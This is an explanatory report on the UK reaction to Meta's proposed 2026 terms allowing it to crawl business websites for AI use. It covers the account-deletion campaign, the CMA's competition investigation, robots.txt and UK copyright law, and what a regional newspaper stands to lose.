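# The UK response to Meta's 2026 website-scraping terms: account-deletion calls, Parliament and the competition regulator

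## Background: UK publishers, Meta and the competition regulator

In October 2026 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and Threads, gave notice of new commercial terms, the contract it sets for businesses that use its platforms. From 30 October, they would have let Meta copy and reuse material from those businesses' own websites. A campaign group, the Movement for an Open Web (MOW), advised publishers to delete their Meta business accounts before that date (Ponsford, 2026, *Publishers urged to delete Facebook and Instagram accounts over T&Cs change*). On 20 October the head of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, told a House of Lords committee that the CMA was taking the plan "very seriously" (Tobitt, 2026, *UK competition watchdog 'very alive' to risks from sweeping Meta scraping change*). Meta postponed the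 terms by three weeks, then put them on hold while it consulted the industry. On 30 October the CMA opened an investigation into whether the terms break competition law, and it has not yet reached a decision.

### What publishers get from Meta, and what AI companies want from publishers

A news publisher uses several Meta services. It runs a Facebook Page and an Instagram business account, where its headlines, videos and links reach people who might never go directly to its website. It buys advertising through Ads Manager, to sell subscriptions, for example, and may also message readers through WhatsApp Business. Ponsford reported that MOW wanted publishers to close all of these accounts, along with Business Manager and Business Suite, which companies use to run their other Meta accounts from one place. A newspaper that left Meta would therefore lose an audience, an advertising channel and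 a way of talking to its readers at once.

It is less clear how large that loss would be. The News/Media Alliance, the trade body for American publishers, argued in *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) that its members could refuse the terms only by "forfeiting access to Meta's massive audience". The Alliance was advocating for its members, who are not British. But the CMA (2026) started from a similar premise when it announced its investigation, describing thousands of UK businesses that rely on Meta to reach customers and audiences. It has yet to establish how dependent they are.

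Much of a Page's value to a publisher comes from links to the publisher's own site, and Meta's treatment of links is also in dispute. The CMA is asking Meta about Meta One, a new subscription service for businesses, after the Federation of Small Businesses raised concerns for small firms that post outside links on Facebook and Instagram without paying the subscription fee. That inquiry is separate from the investigation into the commercial terms.

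AI companies want publishers' articles for two purposes, the first of which is training. A developer feeds a model large amounts of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. News archives are useful for this because they are edited, dated and cover a wide range of subjects. After training, the influence of any one article is spread across the whole model, so nobody can remove it the way they would delete a file. James Rosewell, MOW's director, called the harm "irreversible" for this reason, which slightly overstates it. A company can train a new model without the disputed articles, but doing so is expensive and few publishers could force it to.

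The other purpose is answering questions. A model's training stops at some date, so an AI assistant must find and read current pages when a user asks about recent news. The user gets a summary, perhaps with a link. If the summary is good enough, the user never visits the page on which the publisher sells advertising and subscriptions. The News/Media Alliance complained that its members would be supplying, without payment, products that compete with them for readers and advertisers. It also pointed to the market in which publishers license their content. A free right to the same material could undercut that market, because a company that already has permission through its standard terms has little reason to pay.

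### Crawling and robots.txt

Companies collect articles at scale with a crawler, a program that requests a web page much as a browser does, saves a copy, follows the links to other pages and returns later to check for changes. This practice is called crawling or scraping, and search engines have always worked this way.

Website owners state their wishes about it in a file called robots.txt, a short piece of plain text that sits at the top level of the site. A well-behaved crawler fetches that file first and looks for its own name. Two lines are enough to turn one away:

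```
User-agent: Meta-ExternalAgent
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler. The second gives the part of the site it should not visit, and a slash on its own means the whole site. A publisher that wanted to protect only its archive might write `/archive/` instead. An asterisk in place of the name applies the rule to every crawler, including those used by search engines, so a publisher that still wants search traffic usually lists the unwelcome crawlers individually.

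For Meta that means up to five entries, because its developer page lists five crawlers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026), explains what each is for and whether Meta applies robots.txt to it. Meta AI, in the second row, is the company's assistant.

| Crawler | Main use | Does Meta apply robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| FacebookExternalHit | Fetching the title, description and image of a page that someone shares on Meta's apps | Not always: security checks may bypass it |
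| Meta-WebIndexer | Improving Meta AI's search results | Yes |
| Meta-ExternalAds | Improving advertising and other business products | Yes |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Training Meta's underlying AI models, and indexing content for its products | Yes |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Opening a particular link at a user's request | Not always |

Robots.txt is only a request, and it doesn't stop a website's server from sending pages to a crawler that ignores it. Blocking a crawler requires a measure such as a login, a paywall or a server rule that refuses its connections. As the table shows, Meta reserves the right to bypass robots.txt in two situations: when a user asks its assistant to open a link, and when it checks a shared page for malicious software.

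Meta-ExternalAgent both gathers text for training and builds indexes for Meta's products, so a publisher cannot use the file to block its training use without also blocking its indexing. Blocking Meta-WebIndexer also has a drawback, since Meta tells site owners that allowing it makes Meta AI more likely to cite and link to them. A change to the file can take up to 24 hours to take effect, according to 日本時事新聞, and does not affect copies that Meta already holds.

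Robots.txt also does not settle what a publisher has agreed to in a contract, and Meta and its critics have tended to address different questions. In a statement of 18 November, Meta stressed that it follows robots.txt. The CMA's concern, as 日本時事新聞 notes, is that businesses may have to accept the terms without any choice over how Meta uses their content. Both points can be true, because Meta was describing how it runs its crawlers today, whereas the proposed terms would have given it a contractual permission. A publisher that had accepted them would probably have had weaker grounds for complaint if Meta later changed its practice.

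### The regulator and its two sets of powers

The CMA enforces competition law in the UK and reviews mergers. It can use two sets of powers when dealing with a large technology company, and the difference between them explains much of what happened in October.

The newer set is the digital markets regime, which Parliament created in 2024. The CMA must first designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS), a formal finding about the firm's position in a particular digital activity. It can then impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules written for that firm. The CMA can set these rules in advance, without first showing that the firm has broken any law. It has not designated Meta, and it describes its powers under the regime against firms without a designation as "limited". Its board will consider the next candidates for designation in spring 2027, months after the proposed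 terms were due to start.

The CMA can use the Competition Act 1998 without first designating a firm. The Act's Chapter II prohibition bans any firm from abusing a dominant position, which roughly means exploiting market power so great that customers and competitors can do little about it. The CMA may open a case once it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. During the case it can impose interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest. If it finds a breach, it can fine the firm. *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* (Rijo, 2026) puts the possible fine for Meta at 10%, which under the Act means up to 10% of its turnover. The CMA can start sooner under this Act, but it may lose the time it saves because it has to prove both that Meta is dominant and that the terms are an abuse.

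On 21 October Tobitt wrote that the CMA could take no formal action to stop Meta because Meta had no SMS designation. That was a fair account of the digital markets regime, but it left out the older Act, which the CMA used nine days later.

The News Media Association (NMA) is the trade body for the UK's national and regional newspapers, and its complaints were among those that prompted the investigation. It is separate from the American News/Media Alliance, which has the same initials. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee examines media and technology policy. It can question the CMA in public but cannot give it orders.

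### Timeline, October to November 2026

The journalism site Nieman Lab broke the story and kept a running list of developments, which Tameez (2026) updated to 5 November in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*. The busiest days for the UK were between 19 and 23 October. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms* that MOW took its complaint to the CMA and the European Commission. The News International's *Meta faces pressure as publishers and advertisers urge EU, UK to suspend* (2026) dates the public call for a suspension to Thursday 22 October. Meta announced its first delay the next day, but Rijo (2026) found in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* that Meta's UK preview page still gave the old date that evening.

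| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Nieman Lab first reports the proposed terms, due to start on 30 October | Tameez |
| 16 October | Meta removes the word "train" and limits its use of crawled content to "advertising and business products" | Tameez |
| 19 October | Press Gazette reports MOW's advice to delete Meta business accounts | Ponsford |
| 19 October | The CMA writes to Meta asking for information | Tobitt |
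| 20 October | CMA officials answer questions from the Lords committee | Tobitt |
| 21 October | Date set for a meeting between the CMA and Meta | Tobitt |
| 22 October | Publishers and advertisers call on UK and EU regulators to suspend the terms | The News International |
| 22 October | The American trade body demands that Meta withdraw the terms | News/Media Alliance |
| 23 October | Meta moves the start date to 20 November | Tameez |
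| 28 October | Meta promises a full consultation before any change | Tameez |
| 30 October | The CMA opens its Competition Act investigation | CMA |
| 5 November | Meta takes down the preview of the terms and confirms they will not start on 20 November | Tameez |
| 18 November | Meta publishes a three-stage plan for the consultation | 日本時事新聞 |

The CMA dates Meta's pause to 28 October, but Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, posted that day only that the consultation might run past 20 November and that Meta would delay the changes if it did. The unconditional statement that the changes would not take effect came on 5 November, after the CMA had opened its case. By then, Tameez reports, courts in Norway and Brazil had also issued preliminary injunctions against the terms, so the UK was one source of pressure among several.

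Meta paused only the revisions, so its existing terms stay in force. According to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026), the advertising terms already let the company crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. A publisher that buys advertising on Facebook may therefore have given away part of what the October campaign was trying to protect.

Under its plan of 18 November, Meta will collect objections over the following months, redraft the wording, and take a new version to publishers and regulators in early 2027. It has not set a new start date. The CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026) gives an indicative timetable in which the first round of evidence-gathering lasts until January 2027, so the CMA will be examining the terms during Meta's redraft.

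## What Meta's proposed terms would have allowed

The crawling clause was two sentences long and appeared in Section 1 of the proposed terms, under a heading that Meta had lengthened from "Licences" to "Licences and rights you provide Meta". The first sentence gave Meta permission to collect content from websites, and the second covered what Meta could do with that content. *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026) printed the full UK English text on 16 October.

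### Collecting the content

The clause begins "You authorise us (or any entity acting on our behalf)". "You" is any business that uses Meta's products. Kubicki (2026), in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*, pointed out that this includes a company that runs a Facebook Page or a WhatsApp channel but never buys an advert. James Rosewell of MOW believed that the terms would apply to any business with a Meta account, whether or not Meta called it a business account. Meta's instructions support that reading, because they told businesses that disagreed to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes", which refers to the purpose of the use rather than the type of account. Meta treated continued use as acceptance of the terms.

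The words in brackets extend the permission to Meta's contractors. Publishers usually exclude crawlers by naming them in robots.txt, and Meta lists five names. If Meta hired another company to collect pages, that company's crawler could use a name that isn't on the list. The News/Media Alliance complained that the terms contained no promise to limit scraping to identified bots.

The terms would have let Meta use "web scrapers, bots, robots, spiders, crawlers and user agents" and also "create test credentials". Test credentials are normally dummy logins that developers use to check how a site works for someone who has signed in. On a news site, they could open up articles that the publisher shows only to registered readers. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Nieman Lab that the wording would technically let Meta "sign up as a fake user" to get behind a registration wall, which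 asks readers to open a free account. Meta declined to tell Nieman Lab whether it would also use such accounts to get past paywalls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026), an unsigned summary of the American coverage.

The text is also unclear about paywalls. Permission to create a login does not clearly include free access to a paid subscription, but the clause covers "any content available through" a site, which could include subscriber-only articles. Many newspapers also use metered paywalls, which give each new reader a few free articles before charging. A company that could open unlimited accounts might read a large part of such a site without paying.

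Meta could use these tools on two groups of web addresses. One group is those "associated with your products or services", a phrase the terms do not define. Rijo noted that a retailer might take it to mean its product pages, while a publisher, whose product is journalism, could reasonably take it to mean its whole site.

The other group covers any address that reaches Meta "through your or users' use of Meta Company Products and services". If a reader shared a link to a local paper's court report, that post would be enough to bring the address within the clause, even if the paper had never posted the report on Facebook. On its face, this could cover a website whose owner has no Meta account, and Rijo found nothing in the text to explain how one business could give permission for another's site. Under ordinary contract law it can't, because a contract doesn't take away the rights of someone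 who never agreed to it. But the wording would make it hard for a publisher with an account to argue that some part of its own site fell outside the permission.

Once it reached a page, Meta could "access, index, cache, analyse, collect, retrieve or crawl" it. Caching means keeping a copy. Meta could also "periodically pull updates", which for a news site would mean a continuing supply of new articles. Neither sentence requires Meta to pay the publisher, link back to it, or delete what it has collected if the business later leaves.

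### Using the content, and how Meta changed the wording

The version of the terms that Nieman Lab reported on 15 October would have let Meta use whatever it collected to "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" its products. This passage did not mention AI directly. Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026) relays the technology site Ars Technica's observation that readers were inferring a reference to AI from a single use of the word "train" and the language about scraping.

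The inference was fairly safe because "Meta Company Products" is a defined term that covers Meta's whole range, and Meta's terms of service list "AI at Meta" as one of those products. Grimmelmann read the clause as clear permission to train AI on a news site's content, and possibly to show some of that content to users in competition with the publisher. The word "train" in the clause covered the first use, and "provide" covered the second, in which an assistant opens an article to answer someone's question.

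Meta revised the sentence on Friday 16 October, deleting "train" and replacing the reference to all its products with "advertising and business products". The permission to crawl remained, and the News/Media Alliance quoted it in its letter of 22 October, including the reference to test credentials. Bot Mutiny, following the technology site The Verge, reported that Meta had removed the sentence on uses, but could not establish whether the permission to crawl was still there.

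Most of the commentary on the revision concerned Meta's removal of the word "train". Manic (2026) pointed out in *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* that Meta had kept "develop". Training is a large part of developing an AI product, so the deletion may have had little legal effect. Grimmelmann called the remaining phrase "still broad enough to drive a truck through".

The limit to advertising and business products was probably the more important change. If those words have their everyday meaning, they exclude the assistant that ordinary users talk to on WhatsApp, which is the product most likely to draw readers away from a newspaper. But Meta did not define them. The proposed terms also brought in Meta's Business Agents tools, which are AI products for companies and so seem to count as business products. It is also unclear how the limit applies when one model serves both a business tool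 and the consumer assistant.

The limit also seems to have applied only to content that Meta crawled. A separate new sentence covered content that a business itself posts on Meta's platforms, and allowed Meta to use it to develop and improve Meta Company Products in general. The News/Media Alliance was still quoting wording to that effect six days after the revision. A publisher that posts whole articles or videos to Facebook would therefore have given Meta broader permission to use those than to use the articles on its own site.

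### The terms already in force

Meta defended the update as a consolidation of existing permissions. A spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the language on crawling had been spread across several sets of terms, including those for generative AI in adverts.

There is some truth in this. The existing Commercial Terms date from March 2024 and have no crawling clause. Their equivalent section is four sentences long and deals only with content that a business shares, posts or uploads. But a business that buys adverts through Meta's online tools also accepts the Self-Serve Ad Terms. Kubicki reported that the August 2025 version of those terms lets Meta crawl advertisers' domains and web addresses. According to Southern, Meta may use the results for training.

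| Text | Who gives permission | What Meta may crawl | What Meta may use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Terms, March 2024 (in force) | Any business user | Nothing; the terms cover only content that the business shares, posts or uploads | Not applicable |
| Self-Serve Ad Terms, August 2025 (in force) | Advertisers | Advertisers' domains and web addresses | Uses include training |
| Proposed Commercial Terms, as reported on 15 October | Any business user | Sites associated with the business's products or services, or that reach Meta through anyone's use of its products | Providing, developing, improving, researching, training and maintaining all Meta products |
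| Proposed Commercial Terms, as revised on 16 October | Any business user | The same | Developing, improving, researching and maintaining "advertising and business products" |

The main change in the proposed terms was the number of businesses they covered. Southern (2026), in *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*, described them as widening rights that ad buyers had already granted. Under the proposed terms, a local paper that ran a Facebook Page but had never advertised would have given Meta the right to crawl its website for the first time.

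The revised draft, which deleted the word "train", was more cautious about training than the ad terms that still apply to publishers that advertise with Meta. Meta had also been revising those ad terms before it paused the whole package.

### Which version the UK critics had read

The British criticism reached a wider audience on Monday 19 October, three days after the revision. Ponsford's report that day quoted the sentence beginning "You authorise us", in its British spelling, but Meta had not changed that sentence, so the quotation doesn't show which version it came from. Theo Bamber, chief executive of the NMA, accused Meta of wanting to scrape publishers' sites "to train their AI products", a description that fits the first version better. Bamber may have been using the text of 15 October, or may have read the revision and concluded, like Grimmelmann, that it made no difference.

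The UK critics may therefore have been objecting to wording that Meta had already dropped. That would not affect their complaint that Meta would be able to scrape "anything and everything", because it concerned the first sentence, which was the same in both versions. The claim that Meta was taking AI rights over all of a publisher's content was accurate for the first version. Whether it was accurate for the second depends on how broadly "develop" and "business products" are read.

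### What permission would change in UK law

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, someone who copies a substantial part of an article without a licence from the copyright owner infringes copyright, unless an exception applies. Saving the article on a server counts as copying even if no person reads it. A licence is permission, which the owner can give without charge. A non-exclusive licence needs no signature, so a company can grant one by accepting standard terms. If the proposed terms had taken effect and a publisher had sued Meta for copying its articles, Meta would have replied that the publisher had agreed to the copying.

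That reply would help Meta more in Britain than in the United States. American companies can argue that AI training is "fair use", a flexible defence on which US courts have reached different conclusions. Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, suggested that the clause was a way for Meta to protect itself from that uncertainty. The UK has no such general defence. Its copyright exceptions cover particular purposes, and the one for computer analysis of text and data applies only to non-commercial research. A company that copies British newspapers in Britain to build a commercial product will therefore usually need a licence, which the clause would have given Meta for free.

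In December 2024 the government proposed changing this by adding an exception that would let AI developers copy published work unless the owner had opted out. This was its preferred option for a time, but musicians, authors and newspapers opposed it. In a March 2026 report the government dropped that preference without choosing a replacement, leaving the 1988 Act unchanged. Meta's clause would have mattered even under the abandoned plan, because a publisher that had authorised Meta's crawling would have struggled to claim that it had opted out.

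With or without the clause, the publishers' position is weakened because the 1988 Act applies to copying in the UK, and an American company may well copy and train elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. A UK publisher might therefore have to sue Meta under American law, and the permission would apply there too because the clause has no territorial limit.

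A news archive may be protected by database right as well as copyright. Database right protects the investment in assembling a large collection, and the owner's consent defeats a claim under either right. The test credentials are also relevant to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to gain access to data on a computer while knowing that the access is unauthorised. A company that opened accounts under false names to read a website might risk breaching that Act, but the risk would be much lower if the website's owner had authorised the accounts in advance.

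Newspapers contain a lot of material that belongs to other people, such as agency photographs and freelance articles, and a newspaper with only the right to publish a photograph can't license Meta to train on it. The agency could still sue Meta, but the proposed terms required businesses to indemnify Meta against such claims, according to the News/Media Alliance, so the newspaper might have had to cover the cost. This could have been the most dangerous part of the terms for a small publisher with old or vague freelance contracts.

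A court might also have refused to enforce the clause. Matt Topic, an American media lawyer, told Nieman Lab that enforceability was unclear but that publishers should assume the worst, and called it "a remarkable provision to bury" in terms of service. English law has a rule on buried provisions, which the Court of Appeal applied in *Interfoto v Stiletto* in the late 1980s. A photo library's printed conditions included a very high daily fee for returning pictures late, and the court refused to enforce the fee because the library had done too little to draw attention to it. By the end of October 2026 a national newspaper would have had trouble claiming that nobody had told it about Meta's clause, though a small business with an Instagram account might have had a better argument.

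### The lawyers' reading and Meta's answer

Meta described the clause as routine. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called reports that it would allow the scraping of news sites "false". The company said it wanted to read product details from shopping sites. After the revision, another spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told The Verge that the crawling terms had "only applied to our ads and business products" all along.

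Parts of the clause fit this account well. A shop that advertises thousands of items needs Meta to have its current prices and pictures, which would explain the periodic updates. A dummy login makes sense for checking a page that only customers can see, and "your products or services" suits a shop. It is quite possible that Meta's lawyers drafted the clause with retailers in mind and gave newspapers little thought. But the clause covered any content on any associated site, and if it had taken effect, it would have bound publishers regardless of what Meta had in mind.

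The sharpest disagreement was over robots.txt. Heer (2026) noted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* that the lawyers Nieman Lab consulted thought both the original clause and the revised version might override the file. A contract in which a publisher authorises crawling has a stronger claim to be legally binding than the publisher's request in robots.txt. Meta replied that owners could still use robots.txt "to signal their preferences", and that it had no plans to use the terms as a legal basis for ignoring the file.

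Those answers don't rebut the lawyers' point. "Signal" is a weak verb, and having no plans now doesn't rule out making some later. Rijo observed on 23 October that the preview of the contract didn't mention robots.txt. Ars Technica suggested that Meta's attitude might change once the courts had ruled on fair use.

Publishers that advertise with Meta, such as a newspaper promoting subscriptions on Facebook, would also have risked disrupting their adverts if they used the file to block all of Meta's crawlers. According to the News/Media Alliance, publishers generally have to admit Meta's advertising crawler for their adverts to work, and the terms put no limit on how Meta could use what that crawler collected.

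This part of the dispute is about wording, and Meta could end it by redrafting the terms. It could define "advertising and business products", name the crawlers it will use, commit in the contract to obeying robots.txt, and state that test credentials do not give it access to paywalled content. The Alliance asked to discuss most of these points and argued that, if Meta's public statements were accurate, Meta should have no objection to putting them in the terms.

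The other dispute is about whether to trust Meta with a permission that everyone agreed it had. Heer scorned the idea that a promise on social media could offset a broad legal right, given Meta's public reputation. Pachal (2026), in *Meta's scraping fight shows nobody has set the rules for AI agents*, wrote that a publisher asked about trusting Meta would probably laugh before answering. These opinions about Meta's character are not evidence that it planned to scrape news sites for its assistant, but they do explain why its assurances calmed so few people. A reader who distrusted Meta would look for the worst thing a loosely drafted clause allowed, rather than accept it as harmless.

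Even if the terms were better drafted, publishers could still object that Meta made the permission a condition of using Facebook at all. Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, compared this to tying, which means making customers take one thing to get another. The CMA must decide whether it is an abuse under UK competition law. Angela Mills Wade of the European Publishers Council wanted Meta to ask for "separate, express authorisation" for any use beyond what a requested service needs. A newspaper could then keep its Facebook Page while refusing the crawling or naming a price for it.

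## The call to delete Facebook and Instagram accounts

Meta did not offer the separate authorisation that Mills Wade wanted. The contract let publishers refuse the crawling clause only if they stopped using Meta's products for business, and MOW advised them to stop. Ponsford reported the advice on 19 October in Press Gazette, a trade publication for British journalists. Publishers then had eleven days left to delete their Facebook Pages, Instagram and WhatsApp business accounts, and accounts for Meta's advertising and management tools.

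If Rosewell was right that the terms would bind any business with a Meta account, however the account was labelled, a newspaper could not avoid them by switching its Instagram profile from a business account to a personal one. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers face Oct. 30 deadline over Meta's updated crawling terms*, pointed out that this was Rosewell's interpretation and that Press Gazette had not reported any confirmation from Meta. The contract's test of business use does favour Rosewell's interpretation. That test was already in the March 2024 terms, according to *Stop use option on disagreement with updates* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms.

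Taken literally, that test would also cover Threads and the personal accounts that reporters use to find people to interview, which MOW's list omits. The list also doesn't account for Meta's Platform Terms, which apply to app developers and to websites that use its plugins and similar tools. Anyone who accepts those terms may also be accepting the Commercial Terms, so a newspaper that deleted every account MOW named might still be accepting them by running a Facebook plugin on its own site.

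### Who MOW represents

MOW is a British campaign group that began in 2020 as Marketers for an Open Web. It became known for complaining to the CMA about Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from the Chrome browser. These small files let advertisers follow people between websites. The CMA opened a case in 2021, and Google gave binding commitments the following year. MOW's members include online advertising businesses and publishers, but the group has generally kept their names private, so outsiders can't tell who pays for its work. Rosewell also founded 51Degrees, which sells software for identifying the devices people use to visit websites.

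Advertising businesses have their own reasons for wanting less money to pass through Meta. A newspaper that closes its Ads Manager account may spend its budget with one of Meta's smaller competitors, which loses nothing when the newspaper's Facebook audience disappears. This doesn't discredit MOW's reading of the terms, which American lawyers with no obvious stake largely shared. But a publisher would be wise to work out for itself what it would lose by leaving. A mass departure might also have hurt MOW's complaint to the regulators, since it is harder to argue that publishers depend on a platform they have just left.

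### What the News Media Association asked for

The NMA condemned the terms just as strongly but wanted a different remedy. Its chief executive, Theo Bamber, accused Meta of "arrogant tech platform bullying" and called on ministers and regulators to prevent a "dreadful precedent". In the statement Press Gazette published, Bamber did not advise newspapers on what to do with their accounts.

That is unsurprising, because the NMA had asked Meta to help distribute news in 2023 and could hardly tell its members to give up that distribution three years later. Its members publish more than 900 titles, including The Times, the Manchester Evening News and the Sheffield Star, according to The Irish Times' *British media slam axing of Facebook news as urgent threat to democracy* (2023). That year Meta was closing Facebook News, a section of its app for journalism. The NMA complained that the company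 was doing too little to carry news, and asked for a meeting about how Meta could support publishers and help distribute reliable information. It also raised Meta's decision to stop funding the Community News Project, a local journalism scheme to which Meta had contributed $17 million over five years.

The NMA may also have had a legal reason for caution. Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998 restricts anti-competitive agreements and covers decisions by trade associations. A body that told competing newspapers to boycott a supplier together would at least have needed advice on whether it was breaking the Act. This is an ordinary concern for a trade body, but there is no evidence that it influenced the NMA.

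### The reasoning behind the advice

Rosewell's comments and the text of the contract suggest an argument in four steps:

1. A publisher that goes on using Meta for business agrees to the new terms.
2. Its agreement covers its whole website, including articles it never posted on Facebook.
3. Once Meta has trained a model on those articles, the publisher cannot get them out.
4. The publisher should therefore leave before the terms start.

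The contract's wording supports the claim that use amounts to consent. ConductAtlas' *Policy updates binding on continued use* (2026) quotes the existing terms, under which a business accepts an update by continuing to use Meta's products commercially after "any notice" of it. ConductAtlas has found such clauses on 284 of the 343 platforms it tracks. Under English law, people can generally accept a contract by their conduct if they had fair notice of its terms. Heer, who wrote about Meta's terms from Canada and was not running a campaign, also saw no way to opt out short of deleting the accounts.

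The words "any notice" are a problem for MOW's deadline. Read strictly, they mean that a newspaper which knew about the update and posted to Facebook on 20 October had already agreed to it, and could not undo that by leaving on the 29th. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the notice period pointless, so MOW's date was a sensible one to work to.

The American News/Media Alliance tried to let its members keep using Meta's services without consenting to the terms. It wrote to Meta giving notice that its members did not agree to them, and that Meta could use their content only with express written authorisation. A British publisher could send a similar letter at almost no cost. But courts usually judge agreement by what a party does, and a publisher that objects and then buys adverts has done what the contract treats as acceptance. The letter might be more useful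 later, as evidence that the publisher had no real choice.

The claim about the whole website is true of what Meta could collect, but the 16 October revision had narrowed how Meta could use the material.

The claim that ingestion is permanent also has some legal support. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court held in November 2025 that an image model was not itself an "infringing copy" of the pictures it was trained on, because it did not store them. Under that ruling, an owner who fails to challenge the copying during training has little left to challenge afterwards. Getty obtained permission to appeal.

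But permanence also weakens the case for leaving. If nobody can take an article out of a model, a publisher that leaves protects only the articles Meta has not yet used, and Meta was crawling the web well before October 2026. Mean CEO's *Using Facebook or Instagram for Business?*, a post on a start-up founder's blog, puts Meta's share of AI and search crawler traffic at 7.5% in July 2025 and reports that 19% of top websites block its training crawler. These rough figures suggest that most large sites allowed the crawler. For a newspaper that never blocked it, leaving Meta would mainly protect future articles.

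### What leaving would not end

A publisher that closes its accounts avoids agreeing to anything new, but may not cancel everything it has already agreed to. The existing Commercial Terms give Meta a licence to whatever a business shares, posts or uploads, and the sentence granting it, quoted in ConductAtlas' *IP license grant for commercial content*, gives no end date. Under Meta's general terms of service, the equivalent licence ends once Meta has deleted the post from its systems, which is a reason to delete a Page rather than abandon it. The content licence in the Platform Terms, however, continues after a website stops using Meta's tools.

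The permission that matters today for a publisher's own website is the one Kubicki found in the Self-Serve Ad Terms. A publisher that closes its advertising account has a good argument that Meta can no longer rely on that permission for new crawling, but a much weaker one about old copies, which Meta made with permission.

An American case gives some support to the argument about new crawling. Meta had sued Bright Data, an Israeli firm, for scraping public information from Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) ruled against Meta on its contract claim. Bright Data had once held accounts, but the court would not read Meta's terms as binding a former user forever. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the terms should authorise Meta to crawl a former user's website indefinitely. British courts do not have to follow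 the ruling, and the terms in that case were worded differently from the 2026 terms.

Leaving also does not stop crawling that Meta can do without the contract's permission. Meta's crawlers can still reach public pages unless the publisher blocks them. Meta could still argue that its copying in the United States was fair use, and readers would still share links, which prompt a Meta crawler to fetch a preview of the page. The publisher would gain a better position in a lawsuit, because Meta could not answer a copyright claim by citing the publisher's agreement. This matters to a publisher that is willing to sue or belongs to a group that might, but it may make little practical difference to others.

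### A regional newspaper's decision

Suppose a regional newspaper has a Facebook Page, an advertising account for selling digital subscriptions, and a WhatsApp Business account for sending readers a list of headlines each morning. Under the proposed terms, any one of these would have given Meta permission to crawl the newspaper's whole site, even if the newspaper had closed the other two. This is why MOW's list was so long. Under the terms now in force, the three accounts have different effects.

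| Account | What the newspaper would lose | What it would protect on its website under the existing terms |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Page | Its followers, old posts and comments, and visits from the links it posts | Nothing, because the Commercial Terms have no crawling clause |
| Advertising account | Subscription adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and the results and audience lists from past campaigns | New articles, because Meta would lose its permission to crawl advertisers' sites |
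| WhatsApp Business | Direct contact with readers who signed up for messages there | Nothing, for the same reason as the Page |

While the proposed terms are on hold, a newspaper that shares MOW's worry should look at its advertising account first. It has no reason to delete its Facebook Page unless Meta brings the clause back.

How much losing its Facebook Page would hurt a newspaper depends mostly on how many readers arrive through it, and that number has been falling. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, using data from the analytics company Chartbeat, reported in January 2025 that traffic from Facebook to news sites had dropped by 67% in two years. The data came from publishers in many countries, so they don't show what share of a British regional newspaper's readers comes from Meta. Each newspaper would have to check its own records.

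Suppose a hypothetical newspaper gets a million visits a month and earns £20 in advertising from every thousand. If Facebook supplies 5% of the visits, the newspaper would lose £12,000 a year by leaving. If Facebook supplies 25%, it would lose £60,000 a year, which could pay for at least one reporter. These estimates exclude readers who would have gone on to subscribe and those who would find the newspaper some other way. Leaving is also hard to reverse, because a newspaper that came back after Facebook had completed the deletion would have to rebuild its following from nothing.

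The average UK internet user spent 79 minutes a day on Meta's services in April 2026, according to Ipsos iris data that Abu-Fadel relayed from Press Gazette. Much of that time presumably goes on messages and videos, so the figure is a poor measure of how much news people read there. Press Gazette also estimated that Google and Meta received at least £28 billion of the £46.7 billion spent on UK advertising the previous year, or about 60%. A newspaper that stopped advertising on Facebook would find few alternatives of similar size, and publishers also have disputes over AI with the most obvious one, Google.

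In return for these losses, the newspaper would protect years of reporting on councils, court cases and local sport. Much of this exists nowhere else, which makes it useful to a company building an assistant that answers local questions. But the newspaper may not be able to sell it, because AI companies' announced licensing deals are mostly with large publishers and one regional title has little bargaining power. MOW's advice therefore suited a national newspaper with many subscribers and a valuable archive better than a small local one. The News/Media Alliance made a related point about American publishers, warning that the terms would do most harm to the local and independent titles least able to leave.

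### Charging for scraping, and blocking it

Ponsford reported that MOW also advised publishers to strengthen the terms and conditions on their own websites, to make clear that they prohibit all scraping and will charge a fee for it. Publishers could do this without leaving Facebook or Instagram. Press Gazette had earlier covered a plan by publishers to bill AI companies for unwanted scraping and take them to court if they did not pay.

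The tactic uses Meta's own method against it. The publisher announces a price, treats a company that continues crawling as having accepted it, and sends an invoice. If a court agreed that there was a contract, the publisher could sue for an unpaid debt, which is simpler than suing for copyright infringement because it would not have to prove its losses from the copying. Private car parks in Britain use a similar arrangement. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015) the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a motorist who had overstayed, partly because the signs were large and clear and the company had a legitimate reason for the charge.

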